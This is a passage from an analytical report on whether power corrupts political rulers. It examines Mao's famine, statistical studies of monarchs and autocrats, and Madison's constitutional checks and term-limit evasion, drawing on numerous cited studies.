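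Collectors who could not fill their quotas searched for hidden grain. In Shizhu County, Sichuan, officials beat their subordinates, who then went home and tortured villagers. A commune secretary there announced that anyone who refused to take part in beatings was a rightist. According to Bernstein, between 20 and 50 percent of the people in that commune died.

Officials also kept news from reaching their superiors. A county party secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters, including one to Mao that described mass starvation and false harvest figures. The party publicly humiliated the propaganda official who wrote it and sent him to do hard labour. In 1961 the party admitted that it had wrongly labelled 70 percent of some 3.65 million officials as rightists. Bernstein takes this as a sign that many of them had refused to join in the violence or had otherwise opposed it.

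In the spring of 1960, Mao again expressed concern that people were dying, but he did not press officials hard enough to stop the deaths. In October he received a report that hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. The report shocked him, and he ordered investigations. But he blamed lower officials, whom he called class enemies, rather than the leaders whose campaign they had been carrying out.

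### Retreat, and revenge on the correctors

The government had begun to respond in the summer of 1960. Over the following months it sent workers back to their villages, let families cook for themselves and allowed peasants to grow sweet potatoes on small plots. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves, and China began to import more grain than it exported.

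Early in 1962 Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a conference of 7,000 officials that natural disasters accounted for 30 percent of the famine and human error for 70 percent. He still did not clear Peng's name.

Mao turned on both men in the Cultural Revolution, the mass campaign he launched against his own party in 1966. Red Guards, his young supporters, brought Peng back to Beijing and abused him brutally, and Peng died in 1974. In 1967 one group of Red Guards circulated Liu's 1962 speech about Peng as material for denouncing Liu, who lost his post and died in custody in 1969. Mao had other reasons for the Cultural Revolution, so the famine does not fully explain these attacks, but officials could see what had happened to two men who spoke about his mistakes.

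### How many people died?

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 3.5 million to 55 million, and most fall between 15 and 46 million. Perry Link puts it at 30 million, "give or take ten million", in *Plant less, produce more, harvest less* (London Review of Books).

The range is wide partly because nobody counted famine deaths separately. Demographers compare the total number of deaths with the number they would expect in normal years, so a small error in either has a large effect on the estimate. According to official figures, 10.8 people in every thousand died in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. In a population of about 660 million, that means 9.6 million extra deaths in 1960 alone. The true figure would be 12 million if clerks had missed a fifth of all deaths in both years, but 7.9 million if they had missed a fifth in 1957 and none in 1960.

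The lowest estimates assume that many deaths from earlier years were recorded only during the famine, or that people who moved without registering only seemed to have disappeared. Some of the highest rely on party archives. The historian Frank Dikötter used these archives to estimate at least 45 million deaths, including those from overwork and violence. Ó Gráda, in *Great Leap into Famine*, calls Dikötter's book the longest and most detailed study of the famine in English, but criticises him for giving numbers without discussing their reliability.

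### More grain, more deaths

Meng and colleagues found that in the first two years of the famine, people were more likely to die in provinces that grew more grain per person. There was no such pattern in ordinary years. They estimated each province's production from its weather, soil, land area and population to avoid relying on false harvest reports.

They also calculated that villages kept enough grain from the 1959 harvest to give each person an average of 2,329 calories a day. By their estimate, 1,871 calories would have been enough for heavy work and healthy children. So the famine depended on how the grain was divided.

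Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from productive areas and could not adjust its quotas when harvests fell. In their example, two rural regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B 170. The state always takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B, leaving them 144 and 141 in a normal year. In a bad year, both harvests shrink by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tons. A keeps only 94 tons and B keeps 107, while the city still gets 135. Region A, the more productive of the two, is the only place that goes short, although the country has enough food for everyone.

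Nobody lies in this example. Planners had a reason to fix quotas in advance, because this stopped local leaders from keeping more grain by hiding part of the harvest. Meng and colleagues estimate that the fixed quota system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths. That figure is uncertain, since their main sample leaves out Sichuan and Guizhou, which had some of the highest death rates, and they do not account for how flexible quotas would have affected food supplies in the cities. But if the estimate is roughly right, a well-meaning government with the same rules could also have caused a terrible famine.

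### Officials who wanted promotion

Provincial leaders' prospects for promotion may explain some of the remaining deaths. The party's Central Committee had full and alternate members, and above it was a Politburo of about 20 people. As Farley (2011) explains in *Displays of Loyalty*, the Politburo was nearly closed to anyone who had not fought in the revolution. Full members therefore had little hope of rising further, but alternates could still become full members by impressing Mao.

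In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) reported that the excess grain procurement ratio was about 3 percent higher in provinces run by alternate members of the Central Committee than in those run by full members. They linked this difference to about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people, and estimated that the leaders' rank could explain nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate.

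Those numbers are no longer reliable. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that possible errors in the data and the reporting of the models undermine the core findings. The original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members, and also found that rank affected procurement. Ambition probably made some officials take more grain, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how many people died as a result.

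Provincial leaders also had some freedom to protect people. In Jiangxi they quietly avoided carrying out parts of the Leap and tried to limit the damage. In Anhui, Zeng Xisheng enforced the Leap zealously and reported a deputy governor to Mao for disagreeing with him. Anhui's death rate in 1960 was 68.6 per thousand, the highest in the country.

### Had power changed Mao?

Historians disagree about how much of the famine to blame on Mao. Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* (International Herald Tribune, 2010), calls the famine a direct result of forcing villagers into communes under Mao's campaign. Bramall, in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (2011), uses county records to argue against placing responsibility squarely on Mao and the party leadership. He accepts that their zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths, and thinks the weather played only a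 minor role.

The best evidence that power changed Mao is that he acted against his own earlier judgement. He had warned against taking too much grain, and had seen that fear of the rightist label was making officials starve people. After Lushan he promoted a campaign that made both problems worse. Bernstein concludes that he "wilfully ignored the lessons" of the Leap's first phase. This meets the report's definition of corruption even if Mao gained nothing, because he used his power in a way that violated a standard he had recently endorsed and harmed the peasants.

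But Mao was about as powerful in late 1958, when he condemned the abuses, as in late 1959, when he revived the policies behind them. Peng challenged him between those dates. Years of flattery may have made the challenge harder to bear, and Fast and Chen's experiments suggest that powerful people become more aggressive when they feel incompetent, though the experiments can't show that this happened to Mao. Li writes that Mao began to grow more paranoid after Lushan, which is too late to explain the first wave of deaths. Li lost his post after the meeting, so he was not a neutral witness.

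Mao had also responded harshly to criticism before he ruled China. In 1942 the writer Wang Shiwei criticised the privileges of party leaders in Yan'an, their wartime base. The party denounced and imprisoned him, and security officers killed him in 1947. In 1943 Mao wrote a letter attacking a talk that Peng had given on democratic education. His intolerance of criticism therefore did not begin in 1949, but he already led the party in those years, so neither case shows what he was like without power. The clearer difference is that before 1949 he had enemies with armies who could take advantage of a disastrous policy. After 1949 he could persist with one for much longer, as the opportunity explanation would predict.

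Fear of reporting bad news explains part of Mao's ignorance in 1960, but it does not excuse him, because he had done much to create that fear. Such a famine could also happen without Mao's personality. Up to 6.5 million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932, and perhaps 2 to 3 million in North Korea in the 1990s, under other leaders. Both countries had central planning and rulers whom nobody could remove, so these cases do not show which mattered more.

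China's later history suggests that the rules for collecting grain mattered a great deal. Mao remained in power for fourteen years after 1962 and did not become gentler with his critics, but the famine did not return. The state took almost 30 percent of the grain in 1960 but only about 10 percent by 1965, so villages could get through a bad harvest.

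## European monarchs and modern dictators in the statistical record

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) cites the military historian John Keegan, who wrote that the political history of the twentieth century lies in the biographies of six men: Lenin, Stalin, Hitler, Mao, Roosevelt and Churchill. The first four had hardly any check on their power, and all four were responsible for mass killing. But the list is weaker support for Acton than it seems, because it includes only people who had an enormous effect on the world and leaves out dictators of small countries who did little.

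Suppose 1,000 rulers with checks on their power and 1,000 without behave equally well on average, but the standard deviation of conduct is twice as large among the unchecked rulers. Call a ruler a tyrant if his conduct is at least three of the checked rulers' standard deviations below the average. If conduct follows a bell curve, about 67 of the unchecked rulers would be tyrants, compared with about one of the checked rulers. A list of tyrants would consist almost entirely of unchecked rulers, even though unchecked rulers were no worse on average. About 67 unchecked rulers would also be at least as far above the average, and an admirer of strong leaders could list those instead.

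To find out whether unchecked rulers are worse on average or just more varied, researchers have to study every ruler in a period, not only the famous ones.

### Kings graded by a biologist

Hereditary monarchs are useful for studying whether power corrupts because most of them gained power by birth, so ambition had little to do with it. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They used ratings by Frederick Adams Woods, an MIT biology lecturer who graded each ruler's intellect in the early twentieth century from reference works and national histories. Woods judged 123 of these rulers capable, 128 incapable and 88 neither. He also graded how each state fared under them in areas such as finances, trade, the army, and law and order.

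Woods's grades for intellect can show how much depends on the ruler when nobody can stop him, but not whether power corrupted anyone, because Woods tried to leave moral traits out of the grades.

However, Woods may have called Maria Theresa of Austria able because Austria did well. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore needed something that changed rulers' ability by chance, and used inbreeding. Royals often married relatives without knowing that this could harm their children's minds. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for the child of first cousins and 25% for the child of a brother and sister.

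Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36 percent. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for 12.5 points, and the rest came from marriages between relatives in earlier generations. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and Woods called him an "imbecile". Carlos III, who became king of Spain in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 percent. Woods thought him "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere", and Spain's finances and trade improved during his reign.

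Across all the states, a ruler who was one standard deviation more inbred was about 0.29 standard deviations less able, and his state's territory changed by about 4.7 percent less favourably during his reign. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of ability:

0.047 / 0.29 ≈ 0.16

A ruler who was one standard deviation more able therefore gained about 16 percent more territory. The same method gives a 14 percent increase in the state's urban population.

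Inbreeding and decline might have gone together because dynasties in trouble married their children to cousins for safety, leaving the next generation with both the trouble and an inbred heir. To check, Ottinger and Voigtländer counted only the inbreeding that came from earlier generations, excluding any due to the parents' own close relationship, and found similar results. Woods's prejudices don't explain the results either, since he believed that marriages within successful dynasties produced better rulers.

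### Parliaments and bad kings

Ottinger and Voigtländer then scored, year by year, how far parliaments and other bodies could limit each monarch, on a scale from 1 to 7. They counted a monarch as constrained if the average score from ten to five years before the reign was above 4. Among the other monarchs, an extra standard deviation of ability increased territory by about 14 percent and the number of townspeople by about 16 percent. Among constrained monarchs, ability made no detectable difference to either. In England, for example, able monarchs were associated with a successful state before 1600 but not afterwards, as Parliament grew stronger.

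This result is less secure than the finding that ability mattered. Inbreeding is a weak predictor of ability among constrained rulers in particular. When Ottinger and Voigtländer compared able and less able monarchs directly, ability was associated with town growth at least as strongly under constraints as without them. But they found the same protective pattern when they measured constraints by how often parliaments met instead of using their own scores. Parliaments probably limited both the damage that incapable kings could do and the good that capable kings could do.

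States with constrained monarchs also did better on average. Their urban population grew by roughly 18 to 28 percent more per reign, depending on the method. Parliaments may not have caused this growth, since rich merchants could have built up both the towns and the parliaments. Territory is an odd measure of good government, because a king who seized a neighbour's province would score well regardless of how he treated its people.

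### Growth after a leader's death

Jones and Olken looked at economic growth before and after modern leaders left office. A recession can bring down a government, so a change in growth may cause a change of leader. To avoid this problem, they used only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy. There were 57 such deaths with enough data between 1945 and 2000, and they compared average growth in the five years before each death with the average in the five years after.

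Economic growth changed sharply after some leaders died. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and by 5.9 percent afterwards. But growth fluctuates in most countries, so Jones and Olken had to check whether it changed more than usual when leaders died.

If yearly growth has a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between two averages of *T* years has a variance of 2*σ*²/*T* by chance alone. Jones and Olken divided the squared changes they observed by this figure and called the average *J*. It should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and it was 1.31. In these countries *σ* was 6 percentage points. If each leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better is

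θ = √(σ²(J − 1)/T) = √(36 × 0.31/5) ≈ 1.5

percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and the effect 2.1 points. For leaders of democracies, there was no detectable effect. Autocrats without political parties had especially strong effects, while those with parties had none that Jones and Olken could detect.

On average, though, growth hardly changed when a leader died. It rose by 0.4 percentage points after the deaths of autocrats and fell by 0.5 points after the deaths of democratic leaders, and a gap that size could easily be chance. Autocrats seem to differ a lot from one another, but growth was about as likely to fall as to rise under their successors. Many of those successors were also autocrats, so this comparison can't show whether countries would have done better under democracy.

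### The benevolent autocrat

The economist William Easterly accepts that growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy, but disagrees that some dictators should therefore be very good for growth. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) lists three possible reasons for the difference. The first is that autocrats differ in quality. The other two give the dictator himself no credit: autocratic systems may differ whoever leads them, or democracies may be better at absorbing outside shocks, such as a fall in the price of copper.

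Easterly also found that growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders. A ruler who is good at economic policy presumably stays good at it, so if he were the main cause of a boom, growth should be fairly steady while he is in charge.

Jones and Olken's own figures show how easily luck can look like talent. Imagine a dictator whose country grows 4 points a year faster than expected for ten years. If yearly growth swings by 6 points, luck alone gives ten-year averages a standard deviation of 6/√10, or 1.9 points. The real differences between autocrats have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The best guess is then that the dictator deserves credit for

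4 × 2.1²/(2.1² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.2

points, and luck for the rest. His share shrinks further if the country had just found oil or had unusually good schools before he arrived. Easterly and Pennings, in *Shrinking dictators*, used a more careful version of this reasoning, adapted from research on how to judge schoolteachers. They conclude that average growth during a leader's time in office reveals little about what that leader contributed. Jones and Olken can still be right that autocrats matter, since one can know that some autocrats are better than others without being able to tell which.

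People who admire benevolent autocrats also tend to start from the success stories. Suppose 8 out of 100 autocracies boom and 20 collapse, while 2 out of 50 democracies boom and none collapse. Four out of five booms then happen under autocrats, but it would be foolish to choose autocracy for that reason. Easterly's NYU DRI blog post, *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat*, shows that democracy and growth are positively correlated in data that people often present as showing the opposite. He admits that he chose the version of the democracy scale that gave the strongest result, and he does not claim that democracy caused the growth.

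Economic growth is a narrow test of a ruler's benevolence. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (Millemaci 2025) combines several indicators to infer how much governments cared about long-term development. It finds no evidence of an "autocratic gamble", in which a country might accept the risk of a terrible ruler for the chance of a wonderful one. It concludes that fast growth in some autocracies probably comes from the regime's self-interest.

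Some unchecked rulers have been decent. Machel's successor, Joaquim Chissano, inherited a one-party state and led it to multi-party elections and peace with the rebels. Julius Nyerere, who ran Tanzania as a one-party state, gave up the presidency in 1985. His economic policies had gone badly, which shows that a ruler can be fairly restrained about power and still govern poorly. But such rulers are unusual. *The Dictator Effect*, a 2012 draft by Papaioannou and van Zanden, reports that African leaders since the 1960s have rarely stepped down after free elections.

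### Years in office

If power gradually corrupts people, dictators should get worse the longer they rule. Papaioannou and van Zanden tested this with yearly data on 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. They found that growth fell, inflation rose and democratic institutions weakened the longer a ruler stayed in office, especially in young states. Their four examples are Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast, Mobutu of Zaire, Gaddafi of Libya and Mugabe of Zimbabwe. Income per person rose or held steady early in each man's rule, then dropped sharply.

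*The dictator effect* offers several explanations, most of which don't require the ruler's character to change. A dictator who expects to rule for another thirty years has a reason to let businesses grow, because he can tax them later. When he is old or expects a coup, he gains more by taking what he can now. His advisers may also stop telling him bad news, as Mao's officials did, so he makes worse decisions without meaning to. The published version (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014) adds a "winner effect", in which success changes the dictator's personality. Figures on growth and inflation cannot separate this effect from the other two explanations.

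The pattern could also arise if no ruler changed while in office. A president who willingly retires after eight years does not appear in the data for year twenty. The rulers who do appear clung to power, and they may have been worse from the beginning.

Other researchers have not found the same decline. Grier (2007) reports that growth in autocracies rises for about the first 30 years of a regime, though a regime can outlast several rulers. Jones and Olken test a version of Acton's maxim. If long rule had made leaders worse, growth should improve more after the death of someone who had ruled for decades than after the death of a newer leader. They found that neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted the change in growth. With only 57 deaths, they could have missed a moderate effect, but together these results make it hard to say that rulers generally deteriorate.

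### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, believes he has seen leaders deteriorate. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson published a study of American presidents and British prime ministers over the previous hundred years, in which they proposed a condition called hubris syndrome. In The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Owen describes it as a personality change that people acquire in positions of power. It has 14 signs and symptoms and affects people who have no mental illness and whose personalities seemed normal before.

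This is the change explanation in medical language, but the definition already includes most of what would need to be proved. Someone who was arrogant before taking office does not have the syndrome, however badly he behaves once there, so every confirmed case will look like a person whom power changed. A list of such cases cannot be used to estimate how often power changes people, or to tell whether a surgeon or a novelist of the same age would have changed as much.

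The exclusions also require difficult judgements about people whom Owen and Davidson mostly could not examine. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, reports that Owen saw some hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought he also had bipolar disorder. Owen cleared Truman, Eisenhower, Ford and Reagan. A biographer's picture of a president depends partly on how his wars and policies turned out, so a leader who took a reckless risk and won may look merely bold. Psychiatrists normally also want laboratory findings, long-term follow-up and studies of patients' families to validate a new diagnosis, and these are hard to get for a few dozen heads of government.

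Owen told The Conversation, in *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, that hubris syndrome might take another 20 years to gain acceptance. It describes a type of leader that many people recognise, but there is little evidence so far that it is a disorder. The Psychologist lists the remedies that he and Davidson favour as term limits, accountability and the ability to be laughed at. These would make sense even if the syndrome isn't a disorder.

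### Repression and mass killing

Growth and territory measure how well a country did, which may have little to do with how its ruler treated people. Repression is closer to corruption as this report defines it, because a dictator who jails critics to keep his job uses power for private gain at their expense. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that repression increased as dictators concentrated more power in their own hands.

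This comparison is between dictatorships, so it supports Acton's claim that more power corrupts more. The explanation is less clear. A ruler without strong colleagues has nobody to talk him out of a crackdown, but a ruler who already plans one has a reason to remove strong colleagues first. A frightened ruler might remove his colleagues and order a crackdown at the same time.

The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word "democide" for killing by governments, including deaths they caused through reckless indifference to life. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated the total for the twentieth century at 169,198,000 and attributed 61,911,000 of those deaths to the Soviet Union. He later raised the total to 262 million. According to *Rudy Rummel*, an appraisal from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), he also came to believe that democracies don't murder their own citizens.

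These figures are far less exact than they look. Rummel worked mostly from other people's estimates, and the genocide scholar Barbara Harff objects that he nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She adds that researchers looking for broad patterns do not need absolute precision. That is fair if the exaggeration is about the same everywhere, but if writers have made wilder guesses about Stalin than about less notorious governments, Rummel's method exaggerates the difference between governments as well as the total. His claim about democracies covers only their own citizens, so it leaves out many people they ruled as colonial subjects.

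Even so, the contrast is too large for this to explain. If Rummel's Soviet figure were three times too high, about 20 million people would still have died. The count is less informative about ordinary dictators, because four extreme regimes account for 128 million of the 169 million deaths, or 76 percent. Those cases also involved world wars, civil wars and revolutionary ideologies.

### Worse on average, or more varied?

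The evidence that economic growth varies more under unchecked rulers is much stronger than the evidence that it is lower on average. Jones and Olken found large differences in growth between autocrats but little average change when one died, and Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch's ability mattered mainly when his power was unconstrained. Easterly's work casts doubt on how much of the variation rulers cause, but not on whether it exists.

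When rulers vary more in how many people they kill, the average death toll also rises. Good economic policy under one ruler can offset bad policy under another, but a government cannot kill fewer than zero people. Suppose 97 of 100 unchecked rulers kill nobody and the other three kill a million people each. The average is then 30,000 deaths per ruler. If courts and parliaments would have stopped the three, checked rulers would have a lower average even if they were the same kind of people.

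The record therefore fits the opportunity explanation well. It would also fit the selection explanation if cruel people were more likely to seize power where nothing would limit it. Jones and Olken found hints that autocrats who took power in a coup affected growth more than other autocrats did, for better or worse, but one of their two statistical tests barely showed the difference.

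## The United States Constitution as a design for untrustworthy rulers

The people who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 assumed that some future presidents and legislators would try to take more power than the law gave them, and divided power so that others could stop them. They did not need to know why powerful people misbehave to design it this way. Philosophers and politicians had been moving towards this approach for two thousand years.

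### From philosopher-kings to knaves

In the *Republic*, Plato hoped to solve the problem of untrustworthy rulers by choosing the right people. He proposed decades of education and testing for future philosopher-kings, and denied them private property so that they would have little to gain from office. In the *Laws*, written in his old age, he no longer relied on finding such people. He argued that absolute power makes anyone arrogant and leads them to put private interests first, so officials should be servants of the law.

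The Romans limited emergency power by time, but the limit worked only as long as other people were strong enough to enforce it. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator, who had almost unrestricted command but had to give it up within six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army and resigned about two weeks later. The limit held for some three centuries, and then the Romans went 120 years without naming a dictator to fight a war. In 82 BC the general Sulla took Rome with an army more loyal to him than to the state, and nobody could make him accept a time limit. He became dictator with no end date, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and later retired voluntarily. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him within weeks.

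Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that experience shows people with power tend to abuse it until they meet a limit. He concluded that a government must be arranged so that power checks power.

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume endorsed a maxim of earlier writers that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is a knave who acts only from private interest. Otherwise, these writers warned, people would have to rely on their rulers' good will, which provides no security.

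Hume thought it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact, and he explained it by how people behave in groups. Someone acting alone worries about his reputation, but a member of a party can count on its applause for anything that helps the party. And if self-interest sways even a slim majority of an assembly, the assembly acts as if all its members were selfish. Alexander Hamilton, who later helped win support for the Constitution, borrowed the maxim from Hume's essay.

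### Means and motives

In 1787 and 1788 Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that urged New York to ratify the Constitution. In numbers 47 to 51, Madison explained how the branches of the new government would restrain one another.

Critics complained that the Constitution mixed the branches' powers, since the president can veto laws and the Senate can reject his appointments. In *Federalist* 47, Madison agreed that putting all power in the same hands is tyranny, but he argued that Montesquieu had objected only to giving one branch the whole power of another. Some overlap is useful, because a branch with no say in what the others do cannot restrain them.

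In the next essay, Madison argued that written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", are not enough. Several states had separated the branches in their constitutions, but their legislatures kept taking over the work of governors and courts.

Madison also doubted that the public could settle disputes between the branches directly. Thomas Jefferson had suggested calling a convention whenever two of the three branches asked for one. Madison feared that frequent conventions would weaken respect for the government, and that legislators would usually win because they had the most friends among the voters. He thought regular reviews were no better, because when Pennsylvania tried them, some of the leading reviewers had held the offices they were reviewing.

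Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 51* that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He proposed giving the officials in each branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches.

The Constitution makes public money safer without requiring officials to be public-spirited. Suppose Congress votes $5 billion for hospitals and the president spends it on a new palace. A vain congressman who cares nothing about hospitals may still be furious, because his importance depends on Congress's control over spending. He can demand hearings, vote against the president's next budget or support impeachment. A judge can rule against the president without risking her job or salary.

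Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he defended splitting it into two houses and giving the president a veto. He also counted on the states and the national government to restrain each other. Elections remained the main control, and these arrangements were extra precautions.

In *Federalist* 55, Madison answered critics who feared that a House of Representatives with only 65 members would betray the public. He wrote that people are bad enough to need watching but also have qualities that justify some trust, and that republican government depends on those qualities more than any other form does. His own system of checks depends on them too, because it would fail if judges sold their rulings or voters did not mind theft.

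### Planning for a rare bad ruler

Madison's design makes sense whether or not power changes people, as long as some rulers will be bad and nobody can reliably identify them in advance. A country could sensibly adopt it even if most of its rulers were decent and stayed that way.

Suppose nine out of ten rulers are good. The table shows how much each kind of ruler benefits or harms the country, in billions of dollars. Checks reduce the benefit from a good ruler, who has to bargain and wait, but they also prevent most of the damage a bad ruler would do.

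| | Good ruler | Bad ruler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without checks | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| With checks | +6 | −20 | +3.4 |

The country does better on average if it keeps the checks, even though abolishing them would be right nine times out of ten, which is why someone who thinks about the typical ruler will want to abolish them. If *q* is the share of rulers who are bad, the average is 10 − 210*q* without checks and 6 − 26*q* with them. Checks are worth having if *q* is more than 4/184, or about 2 percent.

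A similar argument applies when rulers differ in how much they misbehave. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) explain that designers of strict constitutions often assume that harm grows faster than misconduct, so they plan for the worst case instead of the average. Suppose the harm is the square of the percentage of the budget that a ruler steals. Ten rulers who each steal 2 percent together do 40 units of harm. If nine steal 1 percent and one steals 11 percent, the average theft is the same, but the total harm is 130.

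The result depends on how much damage a bad ruler can do. If the loss without checks in the first example were 30 instead of 200, the average would be +6, and the country would be better off without checks. Checks that make sense for a president may therefore be wasteful for the head of a public library.

### Do rules for knaves make people worse?

The calculation also assumes that checks do not turn good rulers into bad ones. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argues that they might, because some citizens and politicians may stop caring about the public good if the law treats them as likely cheats. He thinks a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation but should still convey trust.

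The best-known evidence, which the economist Samuel Bowles uses to illustrate Frey's warning, comes from day-care centres in Haifa. Six centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents then came late about twice as often, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. They had apparently felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy.

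An experiment by Bohnet, Frey and a third colleague suggests that moderate enforcement does the most harm. People kept their contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was moderate. When courts offer little protection, people deal only with partners they trust, so those partners have reason to be honest. With moderate protection, people deal with almost anyone, and cheats still often go unpunished. In a survey of research on such effects, Frey concludes that the evidence is compelling and that these effects can sometimes outweigh the ordinary effect of an incentive.

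*In defense of knavish constitutions*, an article in the journal *Public Choice*, replies that politics itself turns people into knaves, so every constitution will produce some. It argues that constitutions with strict constraints also cultivate virtue better than those without them. If politics does make people worse, trusting politicians is not enough to keep them honest.

The day-care fine is also a poor comparison for most constitutional checks, because a parent could pay a small fine and keep arriving late, but a president cannot buy the right to ignore a court. The Brazilian audits are a closer test, and audited towns had less corruption afterwards. Frey could still be right about people's motives, since a mayor may steal less and also care less about the town. But in the example with the table, checks would have to raise the share of bad rulers from 10 percent to about 65 percent before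 the country would do better without checks. Frey's warning matters more for minor officials, whose good will may be worth more than the little that strict rules would stop them from stealing.

### Checks that block good decisions

Hamilton admitted in *Federalist* 73 that a power to stop bad laws is also a power to stop good ones. He accepted this because he thought too much lawmaking was more dangerous than too little. European parliaments likewise seem to have held back able kings.

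Checks that block new laws can do great harm when the existing situation is unjust. In 1922 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made lynching a federal crime, but southern senators blocked a vote. Congress did not pass such a law until 2022. Hamilton's argument works only if the laws that checks block are, on balance, worse than the ones they leave in place.

Term limits raise the same problem, because they remove good presidents along with bad ones. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) reports that South Koreans widely think a single five-year term is too short to govern well. Politicians there have proposed many amendments to allow longer rule, but none that would let the sitting president benefit. Excluding the sitting president is sensible, because nobody proposing the change knows which future president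 it will help.

In Rwanda, by contrast, President Paul Kagame benefited directly. He had led the country through a remarkable economic recovery, and 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again. In the referendum, 98.9 percent voted to allow him to stay until 2034. Kagame accepted, but said he did not think Rwanda needed "an eternal leader". If the support was genuine, the old limit would have denied voters the president they wanted. But such a lopsided vote is hard to interpret in a country where opposing the president may be risky.

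### Presidents who outstay their terms

A term limit requires a president to give up power on a known date, so it is a good test of whether written limits hold. Versteeg and colleagues counted 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018 when a president's final term was due to end. On 60 of them, someone tried to get around the limit, usually the president. That is about a quarter, but Versteeg and colleagues report the figure as one-third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms, perhaps because some presidents left office early. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents tried.

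| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor they could control | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

All of these presidents used legal procedures to change or reinterpret the constitution rather than openly ignoring it, and two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. All 16 attempts to abolish the term limit succeeded, but 11 of the 15 attempts to add just one term failed. This is probably because the strongest presidents sought abolition while weaker ones asked for less, not because voters preferred the more extreme proposal.

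Leaders who had first won power in democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts, so elections do not screen out people who will later refuse to leave. The figures can't show whether these leaders came to love power in office or had always intended to stay.

Courts seldom helped enforce term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found that only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped an attempt to evade them, when it prevented the popular Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts contributed to about 30 percent of the successful evasions, for example by ruling that a limit did not apply. Popular resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso, protesters burned down the parliament. In Zambia, President Chiluba dropped his amendment the day before it was due to be introduced because he realised that parliament might reject it.

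These results support Madison's distrust of "parchment barriers", but they show a gap in his plan. Judges in many of these countries owed their jobs to the president, so they lacked the independence that gives an American judge a reason to resist. Ordinary citizens did more to resist than the other branches did, despite Madison's doubts about asking the public to settle constitutional disputes.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, suggest making term limits easier to obey by letting presidents return after sitting out one term. A president who may return has less reason to fight the limit, and rivals can build support in the meantime. But a president can keep control while out of office, as Vladimir Putin did when Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency for four years. This is risky for the outgoing leader, since four of the six presidents who tried to rule through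 a successor failed.

Since 1951, the United States has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. According to a law review article by Mulholland, Donald Trump has suggested that he is open to a third term, and his company has sold "Trump 2028" merchandise. Versteeg and colleagues generally required concrete steps before they counted something as an attempt to evade term limits, so talk and merchandise alone would not count by their standard.

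### Limits on executives in 2025 and 2026

Several research groups report that limits on governments have recently weakened in many countries. The World Justice Project (2025), which surveys the public and legal experts, found that courts' ability to limit executive power declined in 61 percent of countries. *Afghanistan Ranks 142nd in 2026 Rule of Law Index* (Khaama Press, 2026) reports that overall rule of law scores fell in 62 percent of countries in the 2026 edition of the project's index, and that declines outnumbered improvements for the ninth year in a row. *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (Campomanes, Dannaoui-Johnson and colleagues, 2026) also found a significant decline in the rule of law since 2020, in both rich and poor countries.

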